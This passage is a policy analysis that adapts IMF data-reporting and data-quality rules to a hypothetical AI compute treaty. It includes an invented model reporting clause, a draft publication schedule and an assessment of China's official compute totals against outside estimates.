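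One solution is to excuse the state but have the certifier add its own high-end estimate of the missing chips. Some states that were actually below the threshold would then have to admit monitors. They could avoid this by improving their records, and admitting monitors would be a small burden if nobody there was training large models. A larger objection is that a certifier free to choose the range could push a state it distrusted over the threshold. To prevent this, the certifier would have to publish its method before the figures came in.

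### Chips that a state wants to keep secret

The IMF's guidance note says that national laws, including those on national security, do not excuse a member from supplying required data. The 2024 review takes the same position on domestic law generally and on confidentiality clauses in contracts, but gives members time to change them.

Members sometimes restrict foreign payments for security reasons. In 1952 the IMF decided that its rules cover such restrictions whatever the motive, but that it was not a suitable forum for discussing the political and military considerations behind them. A compute certifier could similarly require a state to count its military chips without asking what they are for.

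Still, the IMF's rule has probably survived partly because Annex A asks for no military data. The nearest test of the rule on sensitive data was currency intervention, in which a central bank buys or sells foreign currency, often to influence the exchange rate. Before the 2024 review, IMF staff had no intervention data for about 50 economies, which held a third of the world's foreign reserves. Governments that withheld the data mostly cited confidentiality. In 2022 staff proposed that members report all foreign-currency purchases and sales by the central bank and by public bodies acting on its instructions. After objections from some of its members, the Board kept the principle that secrecy does not excuse withholding required data, but it limited the requirement to the central bank's own intervention, reported as a net total for each half-year and due six months later.

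A compute treaty has less room for that kind of compromise. Netting makes no sense for a stock of chips, and leaving out military sites could put a state's reported total below the trigger. Even a national total with no breakdown can reveal secrets. If outside analysts could trace 960,000 H100e to commercial data centres, they could infer from an official total of 1,050,000 that about 90,000 were at secret sites.

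The certifier could protect the military figure by announcing only whether the state was above or below the trigger. If a military power refused to give the figure even to the certifier, the treaty could allow each state to leave out a fixed amount. With an allowance of 50,000 H100e, a state that reported everything else honestly could stay below the trigger only if its true total was under 1,050,000. This would be a real concession, but much smaller than a general national security exemption, which would let a government move any number of chips to a military base and stop counting them.

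### When one company owns most of the chips

Under Article VIII, Section 5, members need not supply information so detailed that it would reveal the business of a particular person or company, though many do so voluntarily. The exception seldom limits economic statistics, since a country's GDP reveals little about any one firm. But AI chips have far fewer owners than an economy has firms. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world total.

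The 2024 review explains how the exception applies to the new banking data. Each figure is a total for one type of institution, and a country with only one corporation of that type need not report the figure. The same exception for compute would release a state from the duty to report if a single company owned all its AI chips. A government could bring this about by merging its data centres into one national company.

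Statistical offices face the same problem when one firm dominates an industry. They commonly test how closely the second-largest firm could estimate the largest firm's figure by subtracting its own from the published total. Suppose company A has 900,000 H100e in a country, company B has 100,000 and several small owners share 50,000. Company B subtracts its own 100,000 from the total of 1,050,000 and learns that A has at most 950,000, which is less than 6 percent above the true figure. An office that required a margin of at least 10 percent would not publish that total.

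The United States would pass this test more easily than its 71 percent share suggests. If Google's 5 million H100e are a quarter of the world total, the world has about 20 million, of which about 14 million would be located in the United States. Even if all of Google's chips were there, a rival with 3 million H100e in the country could subtract its own holdings from the national total and learn only that Google had at most 11 million. The risk of revealing one company's holdings is greater in smaller host countries with one or two large campuses.

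But a breakdown by chip model would expose even the American companies. Google designs TPUs, Amazon designs Trainium chips, and each company owns most of the chips it designs, so a national count of TPUs would be close to a count of Google's. Epoch AI already publishes an estimate for Google's TPUs, but its range is 1.4 million H100e wide, and a competitor would learn much more from an official number. Yet the certifier would need the same breakdown to do its own conversion to H100e.

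Statistical offices have three main ways to protect dominant firms:

- **Suppression** means leaving out the revealing figure, and often a second one so that nobody can recover the first by subtraction. This works for a table of industries, but a certifier cannot compare a missing total with a threshold. Leaving out part of the total is no better. For some debt breakdowns, the IMF accepts coverage of 80 percent. If a treaty accepted that for compute, a state with almost 1.25 million H100e could report less than 1 million.
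- **Aggregation** means combining firms until none stands out. For government debt, the IMF asks for foreign official creditors by country and does not ask members to name individual commercial lenders. In a compute treaty, states could publish a range, such as 1 to 2 million H100e, which would hide company A's holding and still show that the state was above the trigger. However, the certifier could not check the range without the figures behind it.
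- **Confidential submission** means giving the office the full figures on condition that it keeps them secret. This is the only one of the three that would give a certifier what it needs.

IMF staff cannot release a member's confidential data without its consent and can lose their jobs if they do, and the IMF's treaty immunities protect its archives from subpoenas. But staff may not withhold required data from the Executive Board, which represents all the other members. The Board very rarely asks for the underlying data, which are usually economic totals. In a compute treaty, the same right would let rival governments see which companies held which chips.

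Secrecy would not overcome the corporate exception, because the exception limits what a member must tell the IMF as well as what the IMF may publish. The U.S. Code's *Obtaining and furnishing information to the Fund* lets the President require any person to supply information essential to answering an IMF request under Article VIII, Section 5. But it repeats the limit by forbidding the transfer of any of that information to the IMF in enough detail to disclose a person's affairs. Under a compute treaty, governments would need this power to collect information, which many may lack, but the treaty would have to drop the ban on passing company figures to the certifier.

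The IMF already gets round the exception when it lends, because it can make data on individual firms a condition of a loan. A country that refuses has not breached its reporting duty but may not get the money. A treaty could make lighter obligations conditional in the same way. A state that wanted the certifier to confirm it was below the trigger would have to supply company figures or face the stricter duties.

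### A model reporting clause

This clause is an invented example that fits the trigger of 1 million H100e. "The council" means the treaty's governing body of member states.

| Model text | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1. By 31 March each year, each party shall report to the certifier the total capacity, in H100e, of all AI chips installed on its territory on the previous 31 December. It shall use the definitions and chip ratings in the annex. | The duty comes from Article VIII, Section 5(a), and the three-month limit from the IMF's default for GDP. Making one set of definitions binding on everyone is new. |
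| 2. The council may add to the data that parties must report. It shall review the list and the chip ratings every year. | The power to add comes from Article VIII, Section 5(a), which the IMF's Board used in 2004 and 2024. The yearly review is new. |
| 3. A party with more than 350,000 H100e shall also report its chips by model and by company, with military chips as a single total. | Asking more of some members follows the IMF's 2024 review. The company figures are new and reverse the corporate exception. |
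| 4. Each party shall use all the information it has, including customs records, and shall send a provisional figure if the final one is not ready. | Article VIII, Section 5(b), the 2004 decision and the guidance note. The mention of customs records is new. |
| 5. An estimate by the certifier or a private body does not fulfil a party's duty to report. | The guidance note's rules on the source and delivery of data. |
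| 6. A party that shows it could not count some of its chips is not in breach if it is working to improve its records. The certifier shall add the upper end of its own estimate of the missing chips, using a method published in advance. | The first sentence is the capacity defence. The second is new, and denies the party the benefit of the doubt on the figure itself. |
| 7. No domestic law, contract or military use excuses a party from counting a chip. The certifier shall not ask what military chips are for. | The first sentence follows the guidance note and the 2024 review. The second adapts the IMF's 1952 decision. |
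| 8. The certifier shall keep company and military figures secret. If a national total would reveal them, it shall publish only whether the party is above the trigger. The council may see the figures only when it considers a suspected breach. | The secrecy rules adapt the IMF's. Publishing only the result and limiting the council's access are new. |
| 9. A party that has not supplied the required figures by 30 June counts as above the trigger from 1 July. | New. |

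Under this clause, the state in which company A owns 900,000 of the 1,050,000 H100e would give the certifier both figures. The certifier would announce only that the state was above 1 million, because the exact total would reveal A's holding. Another state might report 800,000 and show that it could not trace its smuggled chips. If the certifier estimated that there were 100,000 to 300,000 of these, it would add the upper figure to reach a total of 1.1 million, and the stricter duties would start on 1 July without any finding of breach. Unless they suspected a breach, other governments would have to accept both results without seeing the figures, and rival powers might not agree to that.

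## Publishing on a fixed schedule: the Special Data Dissemination Standard

Rival governments would find a certifier's result easier to accept if they could see some of the figures behind it. Article VIII, Section 5 does little to help them, because it requires members to inform the IMF, not the public. This gap mattered in Mexico's crisis of 1994–95. According to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO), lenders needed the missing information on foreign reserves and the central bank's balance sheet as much as the IMF did. In October 1995 the committee of ministers that advised the IMF's governors asked for a publication standard. The Executive Board approved the Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS) in March 1996, for countries that borrow or hope to borrow on international capital markets.

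The Asian crisis of 1997–98 led the IMF to add a reserves template to the standard. Subscribers use it to report their reserves alongside the foreign-currency payments that fall due, or might fall due, within a year. Without those figures, a country's reserves can look large even if its central bank has already promised much of the money to others.

### What subscribers promise

Subscription is voluntary, but a country that subscribes accepts binding rules. The rules are in an annex to the IMF's *Summing Up by the Acting Chairman* (1996), which the Board last amended in 2022. They cover four areas, which the IMF calls dimensions.

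The first is coverage, periodicity and timeliness, meaning which data a country publishes, how often and how soon. The standard requires 19 categories of data. Official reserves are monthly and due within a week, consumer prices are monthly and due within a month, and GDP is quarterly and due within a quarter. The standard pairs slow, complete statistics with quick, partial ones. GDP takes months to compile, for example, so subscribers also publish a monthly index of production. A country may publish two categories late or less often than prescribed, usually by no more than one period, but it can't choose reserves or external debt.

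The second dimension is public access. Subscribers announce release dates in advance and release each figure to everyone at the same time. A government that has announced a date for its inflation figure can't quietly hold the figure back after seeing it.

Integrity, the third dimension, concerns political interference. Subscribers publish the terms on which their statisticians work, identify who in government sees the data before release, and label ministers' comments as such. They also explain revisions and give notice of major changes in method. Such notice would matter for compute, because switching from 8-bit to 16-bit speeds as the measure can by itself move a state across the trigger.

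The standard covers the fourth dimension, quality, through disclosure rather than direct measurement. Subscribers publish their sources and methods, along with enough detail for readers to check one figure against another. They must also disclose where they depart from international methods. Most Executive Board directors favoured that last rule in a review that the IMF (2008) summarised. The financial crisis had by then drawn attention to weak statistics.

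The metadata go on the IMF's Dissemination Standards Bulletin Board, a public website. The figures go on a national page that links to it and shows at least the two latest values in each category. IMF staff monitor these pages electronically and publish a yearly report on each subscriber.

### What subscription vouches for

Every January, each subscriber has to state that its metadata, which describe its methods, are accurate or send corrections. The IMF calls this certification, but no one certifies the figures themselves. IMF staff check that the required data were published in full and on time, and that the explanations are included. The legal text leaves responsibility for the accuracy of both data and metadata with the subscriber.

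The IEO notes that Argentina subscribed early and remained a subscriber throughout the dispute over its inflation figures. According to the IMF (2016), the Board found in July 2011 that the country had supplied inaccurate inflation and GDP data, censured it in February 2013 and lifted the censure in November 2016. The yearly reports for 2012 to 2014 recorded that Argentina met the integrity dimension and mentioned the censure only in a footnote to the discussion of quality.

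Greece is a similar case. It subscribed in November 2002 and, according to the IMF, met every requirement at the time. Two years later Eurostat reported that Greek deficit and debt figures had been wrong as far back as 1997.

The SDDS rules on method also have a gap, because they require a government to give notice of a major change but not of a decision to keep its old method. In February 2026 the head of Argentina's statistics agency resigned over the government's decision to delay an updated way of calculating inflation, according to Reuters' *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (2026).

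The state that reports 940,000 H100e instead of 1,050,000 could therefore satisfy a compute version of the SDDS. If its statistics office disclosed in the metadata that it had left out chips still in crates, readers could adjust the total. But the standard would not reveal a military site that officials had left out without saying so. Outsiders could test the official number against other evidence, as private firms and provincial governments in Argentina did when they calculated their own price indices.

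### When a subscriber stops publishing

The IMF treats a lapse as serious if required data are missing, incomplete or frequently late. For external debt and the reserves template, any delay is serious. Staff first try to settle the matter with the country's SDDS coordinator, and then the case moves up a fixed ladder. For a yearly or quarterly figure it runs as follows:

1. After six months of unsuccessful talks, staff start the formal nonobservance procedure.
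2. Three months later, they ask the country's Executive Director for help.
3. After another three months, the Managing Director writes to the country's governor at the IMF.
4. Within three more months, a note on the bulletin board tells the public that the country is not observing the standard.
5. A year after the note, the Managing Director takes the case to the Executive Board, which can end the subscription by deleting the country's metadata.

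The public note thus appears up to 15 months after staff first raise the problem, and the Board takes up the case after about 27 months. For monthly data, the first step takes three months instead of six. If a state stopped publishing and its compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for the world, its stock would more than triple before the note appeared and grow more than eightfold before the Board met. A compute treaty would need deadlines in weeks and a stronger final sanction, since an SDDS subscriber can leave at any time by writing to the Managing Director.

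The *Tenth Review of the International Monetary Fund's Data Standards Initiatives* (2022) reports that staff had not used this procedure since the Board revised it in 2012. The review attributes this to subscribers' strong statistical offices and early talks with staff, and calls the system largely "self-policing". That is plausible for punctuality, but the period includes the years of Argentina's censure, so a clean record under the procedure is little evidence that the figures were right.

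The 2022 review also added an exception for events beyond a government's control, such as natural disasters, epidemics and wars. Staff can suspend the procedure for up to 12 months at a time and 36 months in all, and a public note gives the reason. The pandemic had delayed some data in all 77 countries and territories in the SDDS and the tier above it, though all but eight had caught up by the end of January 2022. An exception for war would be hard to defend in a compute treaty, because a government at war has an unusually strong reason to hide how many chips it has. The treaty could excuse the late report and still treat the state as above the trigger, as the model clause does with any state that reports nothing.

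### The tiers below and above

The SDDS is the middle of three tiers. The enhanced General Data Dissemination System (e-GDDS) is for countries whose statistical systems are still developing. It encourages them to publish 15 categories of data but requires none. SDDS Plus is for countries whose financial sectors matter to the rest of the world. It requires 28 categories, but a country can join with five of the nine that SDDS Plus adds to the SDDS and take up to five years to publish the other four.

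In January 2022 the e-GDDS had 111 participants, the SDDS 50 and SDDS Plus 27. These 188 economies included all but seven of the IMF's members. However, 43 of the participants in the e-GDDS, the lowest tier, published only descriptions of their methods and no data through the system. The United States was in SDDS Plus, China in the SDDS and the United Arab Emirates in the e-GDDS, so several states with large AI data centres, built or planned, already follow some version of these rules for their economic statistics.

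Countries choose their own tier, and the IMF helps those that want to move up. Six countries, including China and Saudi Arabia, rose from the lowest tier to the SDDS between 2015 and 2022. A compute standard could use tiers too, but the size of a state's compute stock would have to determine its tier, because otherwise a state near the trigger could choose the least demanding one.

### Does publishing lower borrowing costs?

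The IMF hoped that lenders would reward openness with lower interest rates. Lenders charge a risky government more interest than a safe one, and the difference, called the spread, should shrink if better data make the borrower look less risky. Economists measure spreads in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point.

Cady (2005), in *Does SDDS Subscription Reduce Borrowing Costs for Emerging Market Economies?*, examined new government bonds that several emerging economies issued in dollars, yen and euros. After a country subscribed, its spreads averaged close to 20 percent lower, or about 55 basis points. On a $1 billion bond, that would save $5.5 million a year. Cady's 2004 working paper of the same title estimated about 75 basis points, so the result was sensitive to the details of the analysis.

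Governments choose when to subscribe, so the countries that join may differ from the rest in ways that would lower their spreads anyway, which statisticians call a selection problem. For example, a new finance minister might join the SDDS, cut the deficit and strengthen the central bank in the same year, and lenders might care only about the last two.

Choi and Hashimoto (2017), in *The Effects of Data Transparency Policy Reforms on Emerging Market Sovereign Bond Spreads*, tried to deal with this in two steps. They first showed that a country's decision to join was largely independent of its macroeconomic development. Then, in an event study, they tracked spreads around the date a country joined either the SDDS or the tier below, and found them 15 percent lower a year later. In the version published in 2018, the effect was 13 percent. Their first step makes selection less likely but can't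 exclude it, because lenders may learn of a change of government or a promise of reform before it shows up in economic data.

Other economists estimated that spreads fell by 11 percent on average when countries chose to become more transparent. They used the timing of the IMF's reports on its members. The IMF had already set the dates of these reports when members gained the option of publishing them, so when each government faced that choice did not depend on its finances. The countries that had been least open and those with small debt markets gained most.

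That design is the most convincing of the three, but a later result casts some doubt on it. Moretti's *Transparency and Emerging Market Bond Spreads* (2012) compared 18 emerging economies according to what they published. It found that releasing the IMF's Article IV reports had a negligible effect on spreads, while publishing the IMF and World Bank's assessments of how well a country follows international standards lowered them by nearly 30 basis points between 1999 and 2007. Lenders may have valued an outside judgement more than another set of official documents.

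The studies make it likely that subscribing lowers borrowing costs for emerging economies, though the size of the reduction is uncertain. They provide much less evidence about rich countries. When IMF staff repeated the analysis for the 2022 review, they found lower spreads after subscription, with the largest reductions in countries with weak governance. But they left out SDDS Plus countries because they expected those countries' bonds to respond less. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, could expect little reduction in its borrowing costs. The studies also measure the benefit of subscribing, which a government that published false figures on time would receive until someone discovered they were false.

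### Rewards for publishing compute data

Lenders have little reason to care how many AI chips a country has, so a compute standard would need a reward other than lower borrowing costs. The IMF itself counts SDDS subscription, or good progress towards it, in a country's favour when the country applies for the Flexible Credit Line, a standing loan facility for members with strong policies. A treaty body could also offer something that it or its members control. The options below are design suggestions, and the borrowing-cost studies aren't evidence of how well any of them would work.

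Access to chips is the closest substitute for cheap credit. Countries that export advanced chips could grant licences sooner, or for more chips, to states that publish on schedule. This would suit importers such as the Gulf states, but it offers nothing to the United States and less to China as Chinese chipmakers improve. It could also backfire if exporters used the published totals to decide who already had enough, because a state would then be better off hiding its chips. Licences would therefore have to depend on whether a state published, regardless of the totals it reported.

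For the largest powers, the best reward for publishing on schedule is probably access to each other's figures. The United States and China could agree to publish on the same day, with either free to stop if the other did. Each would then lose information by breaking the schedule, but either could still publish false figures. A government that thought its intelligence services already knew the other's total would also lose little by stopping.

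A treaty could also penalize states for not reporting, as the model clause does by counting any state that does not report as above the trigger. This works even on a state that wants neither chips nor information from others, as long as it stays in the treaty. It is the only one of the three incentives that a treaty body could apply without help from chip exporters or cooperation from a rival.

### How much a delay costs

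Suppose a state has 800,000 H100e on 31 December, or 80 percent of the invented trigger, and its stock grows by 177 percent a year. That is slightly faster than the world rate of 2.6-fold, which is growth of 160 percent. After *t* years the state has

800,000 × 2.77^*t* H100e.

After six months, *t* is 0.5 and the multiplier is about 1.66, so the state has 1.33 million H100e, or 133 percent of the trigger. (At the world rate it would have 1.29 million.) It passes the trigger of 1 million after about 80 days, around 21 March. Its yearly report is due on 31 March, about ten days later, and could truthfully state that it was below the trigger in December.

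The invented clause makes matters worse because it requires only one chip count a year. At the next count, on 31 December, the state would have 2.2 million H100e, and the stricter duties would start the following July. By then the state would have about 3.7 million, nearly four times the trigger, and would have been above the trigger for more than 15 months without breaking any rule.

Quarterly counts with a one-month publication delay would shorten this lag greatly. The 31 March count would be 1.03 million H100e, and the public would know by 30 April, about 40 days after the state crossed the threshold. The treaty's duties could then start a month or two after publication.

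The treaty could instead set a lower trigger, but it would have to be about 600,000 to ensure that a state growing at this rate was still below 1 million six months after the count. Slow-growing states would then face the stricter duties years before they needed to, or for no reason. More frequent figures seem the better solution, although they wouldn't completely solve the problem, because compute does not grow smoothly. A single campus the size of Stargate UAE, with 253,000 H100e, could take the state from 800,000 to above 1 million at once, so other governments would also need to know what was about to be installed.

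### A draft schedule for compute

The schedule below is invented. It would apply to states with more than 350,000 H100e, the level at which the model clause already requires details. It would add to the yearly report required by that clause.

| Figure to publish | How often | Longest delay | Nearest SDDS rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute installed on the state's territory | Quarterly | One month | Official reserves: monthly, one week |
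| Compute in storage, and compute retired during the quarter | Quarterly | One month | None |
| Compute due to be installed within a year | Quarterly | One month | Reserves template, with payments due within a year: monthly, one month |
| Imports and exports of AI chips, by partner country | Monthly | Six weeks | Goods trade: monthly, eight weeks |
| AI chips made in the country | Monthly | Six weeks | Production index: monthly, six weeks |
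| Power capacity of large data centres in use | Quarterly | One month | None |
| Compute that the country's companies rent abroad | Quarterly | Three months | International investment position: quarterly, three months |

A one-week deadline, like the one for reserves, would probably be too short. A central bank can look up its own accounts, but a statistical office would have to collect returns from many data centres. During the pandemic, the SDDS data with the shortest deadlines were most often late.

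States would also publish a release calendar before each year began and confirm their metadata every January. The model clause's secrecy rules would still cover figures that reveal one company's chips or the armed forces' chips.

These figures should add up, apart from the forecast, the power capacity and the compute rented abroad. Installed compute at the end of a quarter equals the amount at the start, plus production and imports, minus exports, retired chips and any increase in storage. Suppose a state that makes no chips reports 700,000 H100e in September and 800,000 in December, and its customs service records net imports of 260,000 in between. Unless 160,000 H100e went into storage or out of service, the December figure is too low, and anyone with the published tables could ask why. Suppliers' export records would help expose falsified import figures, but smuggled chips would escape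 this check because they would be missing from both countries' trade figures and probably from the installed total.

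## Judging how a figure was made: the Data Quality Assessment Framework applied to compute

Anyone can check whether a country's published tables add up, but finding out how its statisticians work usually requires a visit. The IMF's first country reports on data hardly covered the statisticians' methods. They compared what a government published with the SDDS, and staff wrote the 1999 reports on Argentina and the United Kingdom from questionnaires, without a visit. The Statistics Department had begun work on a fuller assessment method in 1997. According to the IMF's *Review of the Fund's Experience with the Data Module ROSCs* (2003), the Board approved the result, the Data Quality Assessment Framework (DQAF), in July 2001.

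### Six headings and 51 indicators

The DQAF has six headings. One covers what the IMF calls prerequisites, the conditions an office needs before it can produce good statistics, and the other five are dimensions of quality. Each heading divides into elements, and each element into indicators. The IMF's 2006 factsheet, *Data Quality Assessment Framework*, lists them all.

| Heading | What assessors look for | Elements | Indicators |
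|---|---|---|---|
| Prerequisites | Legal powers, staff, money and a concern for quality | 4 | 10 |
| Integrity | Impartial statisticians who work under public rules | 3 | 8 |
| Methodological soundness | Definitions, scope and classifications that follow international standards | 4 | 6 |
| Accuracy and reliability | Good source data, sound techniques, and checks on the results | 5 | 10 |
| Serviceability | Frequent, prompt and consistent figures, with orderly revisions | 3 | 8 |
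| Accessibility | Clear data and metadata, and help for users | 3 | 9 |

The framework has two more levels below the indicators, which vary by type of statistic. The IMF's *Data Quality Assessment Framework (DQAF) for National Accounts Statistics* (2003) sets them out for GDP. One indicator under prerequisites is that a legal mandate, or some other measure, gets firms to report. For GDP, assessors check that the statistical office has the authority to collect the data it needs, and that the penalties for misreporting deter firms even if the office rarely uses them. Under serviceability, they check that GDP calculated from production matches GDP calculated from spending, or that the gap has stayed small and stable.

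A compute certifier could keep most of the indicators, but it would drop a few, such as the one on valuing things at market prices, and write its own detailed questions about chips. Methodological soundness would be hard to assess, because the IMF judges it against internationally accepted standards and compute has none. An assessor could say whether an office had explained its method, but not whether the method was right.

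IMF assessors rate each element as observed, largely observed, largely not observed or not observed. "Largely observed" allows some departures from good practice, as long as they cast no doubt on the office's ability to follow it. "Largely not observed" means the government must take significant action. Assessors don't combine the ratings into an overall score, so a good rating for laws cannot offset a poor one for source data.

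### What a mission does

The IMF presents the ratings in a Report on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSC), a series that also covers subjects such as banking supervision. The IMF needs the government's invitation to do the assessment and its agreement to publish the report.

A team of statisticians spends about two weeks with officials, going through the elements for up to six sets of economic statistics. The team asks for internal procedures as well as published material, and talks to banks, rating agencies and research institutes that use the figures. An office with a written rule may not get a good rating if its practice falls short, and an office without the rule can still get one if it achieves the same result another way. The team discusses a draft report with the government before leaving, and the government's response accompanies the final version.

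The 2003 review covered 15 published reports on countries from Botswana to Sweden. Monetary statistics came out best on nearly every dimension and government finance statistics worst. Banks send their figures straight to the central bank, which can compile them fairly easily, while many finance ministries had incomplete figures for anything outside the central government's budget. Compute statistics could resemble either kind. Where a few cloud companies own most of the chips, an office could collect returns from each of them, much as a central bank does from banks. Chips at military sites, universities and small firms would be harder to cover.

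Most countries had sound statistical laws but too few trained staff and too little source data. Some also had problems with independence. One statistical office could not collect data until a minister had set the questions and the national assembly had approved them. In another case, outside influence seemed to have delayed new weights for the consumer price index. The review found that countries with strong legal frameworks generally had better statistics. This link is plausible, but 15 countries is a small sample, and the same teams rated both the laws and the statistics, so a good impression of one may have influenced their rating of the other.

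Missions were expensive, making up 10 percent of the Statistics Department's trips in the 2002 financial year but 30 percent of its travel costs. Reports took nearly seven months on average to be published after a mission ended, and Costa Rica's took 13. Some governments complained that a report described only one point in time. Several wanted a new assessment after they had made improvements, but the department had not yet done any reassessments.

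The IMF had published about 100 of these data reports by August 2006. It appears to have produced few in the past decade. The DQAF has lasted better as a checklist. IMF staff use it when they advise statistical offices, and some offices use it to assess themselves. Lebanon's central bank and Hong Kong's statistics department had both tried self-assessment by 2006.

### China's two totals

China announces a national total for "intelligent computing", its term for AI computing capacity. In July 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the total at the end of June at 2,185 EFLOPS, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots, and Next-Generation Communications* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. Xinhua's (2026) report on a State Council press conference adds that the figure is in FP16, or operations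 on 16-bit numbers.

In August Hu Jianbo, the director of the National Institute of Data Development, gave a total of 2.4 million PFLOPS, or 2,400 EFLOPS, for the same date (Internet Info Agency, 2026). This is nearly 10 percent above the ministry's figure.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives these conversions:

| Date | Who announced it | EFLOPS | H100e |
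|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | Ministry | 748 | 756,000 |
| End of June 2025 | Ministry | 788 | 796,000 |
| End of 2025 | Ministry and National Data Administration | 1,590 | 1,606,000 |
| End of March 2026 | Ministry | 1,882 | 1,901,000 |
| End of June 2026 | Ministry | 2,185 | 2,207,000 |
| End of June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2,400 | 2,424,000 |

The ratings suggested below are a desk exercise. The DQAF has no version for compute, and an outsider has only the announcements of the officials who compiled the figures. An IMF team would question those officials.

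**Prerequisites.** The DQAF's first indicator is that someone has clear responsibility for the statistic. In China at least two bodies announce compute figures, and their figures used to agree. In August 2025 the head of the National Data Administration gave a total of 780 EFLOPS (China Daily, 2025), within about 1 percent of the ministry's latest figure. For the end of 2025 both bodies gave 1,590 EFLOPS. Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) reports the ministry's figure, and Gao's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026), a news story about the administration's yearly report, gives the administration's.

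Hu described the 2.4 million PFLOPS as 50.9 percent more than at the end of 2025, which implies the same starting point as the ministry's, 1.59 million. The ministry's figures show an increase of only 37 percent. The two counts therefore diverged within six months by more than rounding can explain. One body may have added a type of data centre or used later returns. The gap is equivalent to 217,000 H100e, more than a fifth of the invented trigger. Unless the two bodies could reconcile their totals, an assessor would probably rate responsibility and coordination as largely not observed.

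**Integrity.** The ministry counts capacity that it is also trying to expand. Officials announced the June total at a briefing on industrial progress, along with plans to use computing facilities more efficiently. They now have a reason to overstate the total, because growth looks like success, but a treaty trigger would give them a reason to understate it. Under the DQAF, statisticians should choose sources and techniques on statistical grounds alone, and the announcements don't show whether the ministry's staff do this. A fair assessor would leave integrity unrated until a mission had asked who sees the total before its release and who can change it.

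**Methodological soundness.** The totals appear to come without a published method, so it is unclear which chips count, whether they must be running, and whether the office uses dense speeds or sparse ones, which are twice as high. China's end-2025 total of 1,590 EFLOPS would be about 60 percent above the hypothetical trigger of 1 million H100e if every speed were dense, but below it, at about 803,000 H100e, if every speed were sparse.

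The officials have also changed the numerical precision at which they measure capacity. An official figure for the end of 2024 was 90 EFLOPS. If it were measured on the same basis as the later figures, capacity would have grown more than eightfold in the next three months. Gu Yekai reported that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put the 2024 total at 725 EFLOPS, so the official figure almost certainly counted 32-bit operations.

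A single announcement in 2025 probably mixed the two measures. Digital China Summit (2025) reports the ministry's 748 EFLOPS as 35 percent of the country's total computing capacity, AI and otherwise, which would make the total about 2,140 EFLOPS. But *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the national target for 2025 as 300 EFLOPS in 32-bit operations, and 35 percent of that is only 105 EFLOPS. Most likely, somebody combined a 16-bit total with a percentage calculated in 32-bit operations. Methodological soundness would rate as "largely not observed" at best.

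**Accuracy and reliability.** An assessor would start with the second half of 2025. The total had grown by 5 percent in the spring, from 748 to 788 EFLOPS, the figure in Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). It had doubled by December, and growth then slowed to 18 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 16 percent in the second.

The doubling would have required about 810,000 H100e of newly counted chips in six months. Epoch AI's central estimates for all of 2025 are 530,000 H100e for Huawei's chips and 480,000 for smuggled ones. Smaller Chinese chipmakers and Nvidia's legal sales early in the year added more, so the increase is possible, but much of the year's supply would have had to go into service in the second half. The number of server racks in use rose by only about 27 percent over the same months, but this does not contradict the doubling, because newer chips provide more computing power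 per rack.

The ministry may also have begun to count data centres it had previously missed. If so, part of the 177 percent growth it reported for the year to June 2026 came from wider coverage rather than new chips. The difference matters for a treaty because a state that really grew that fast would go from 400,000 H100e to above the trigger within a year, while one that had only improved its records might have been close to the trigger all along.

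**Serviceability.** An assessor could rate China's timeliness as "observed". The ministry announced its figures for December, March and June about three weeks after each date, which would meet even the one-month limit in the draft schedule for compute. World Internet Conference (2026) reported the March figure in English by 22 April.

Consistency is weaker, because of the two June totals and the changes of precision. Provincial figures might help, but only if they used the same units. The Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) puts the province's AI capacity at 65.5 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. If Jiangsu counted 16-bit operations, it had about 4 percent of the national total. If it counted 32-bit operations, it had about a third, assuming the roughly eightfold ratio between the two 2024 figures. A complete set of provincial totals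 with the precision stated would let anyone check the national total.

**Accessibility.** Readers can easily find the figures but not explanations of them. CCTV News's English account of the June figure omits even the precision. Such gaps can lead to misleading comparisons, as in The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. The headline compares the ministry's March total with the Chinese machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers. That list uses a more demanding 64-bit test and includes only systems that their owners submit, and China has stopped submitting its most advanced ones. The article warns that the two are not directly comparable, and estimates that the total would fall from 1,882 to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS on the Top500 standard. An assessor could rate access to the data as largely observed but access to metadata as largely not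 observed, or worse.

### Comparing the total with outside estimates

One DQAF indicator is that an office checks its results against other information where it can. Outsiders can do the same for China's total for the end of 2025, because Epoch AI and the newsletter ChinaTalk have estimated the country's stock for around that date.

Smuggling is the hardest part to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100e of chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, discounts doubtful claims, and allows for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that the authorities and the press detect about a quarter of smuggling, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each one sells, which gives 700,000.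 Together they give a central estimate of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI says the alleged smuggling equals roughly a quarter of the chips that China bought legally or made itself, which suggests those chips total about 1.2 million H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gets a somewhat higher figure by adding up sales of each chip model, including models from Alibaba, Baidu and smaller Chinese chipmakers.

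| Compute in China around the end of 2025 | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Official total, if all speeds are dense | 1.61 |
| Official total, if all speeds are sparse | 0.80 |
| Epoch AI, without smuggled chips | about 1.2 |
| Epoch AI, with smuggled chips | about 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| ChinaTalk, without smuggled chips | 1.36 |
| ChinaTalk, with smuggled chips | 1.82 |

Epoch AI's range allows only for uncertainty about smuggling. ChinaTalk's headline figure is higher, at 2.8 million H100e, because it includes about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad.

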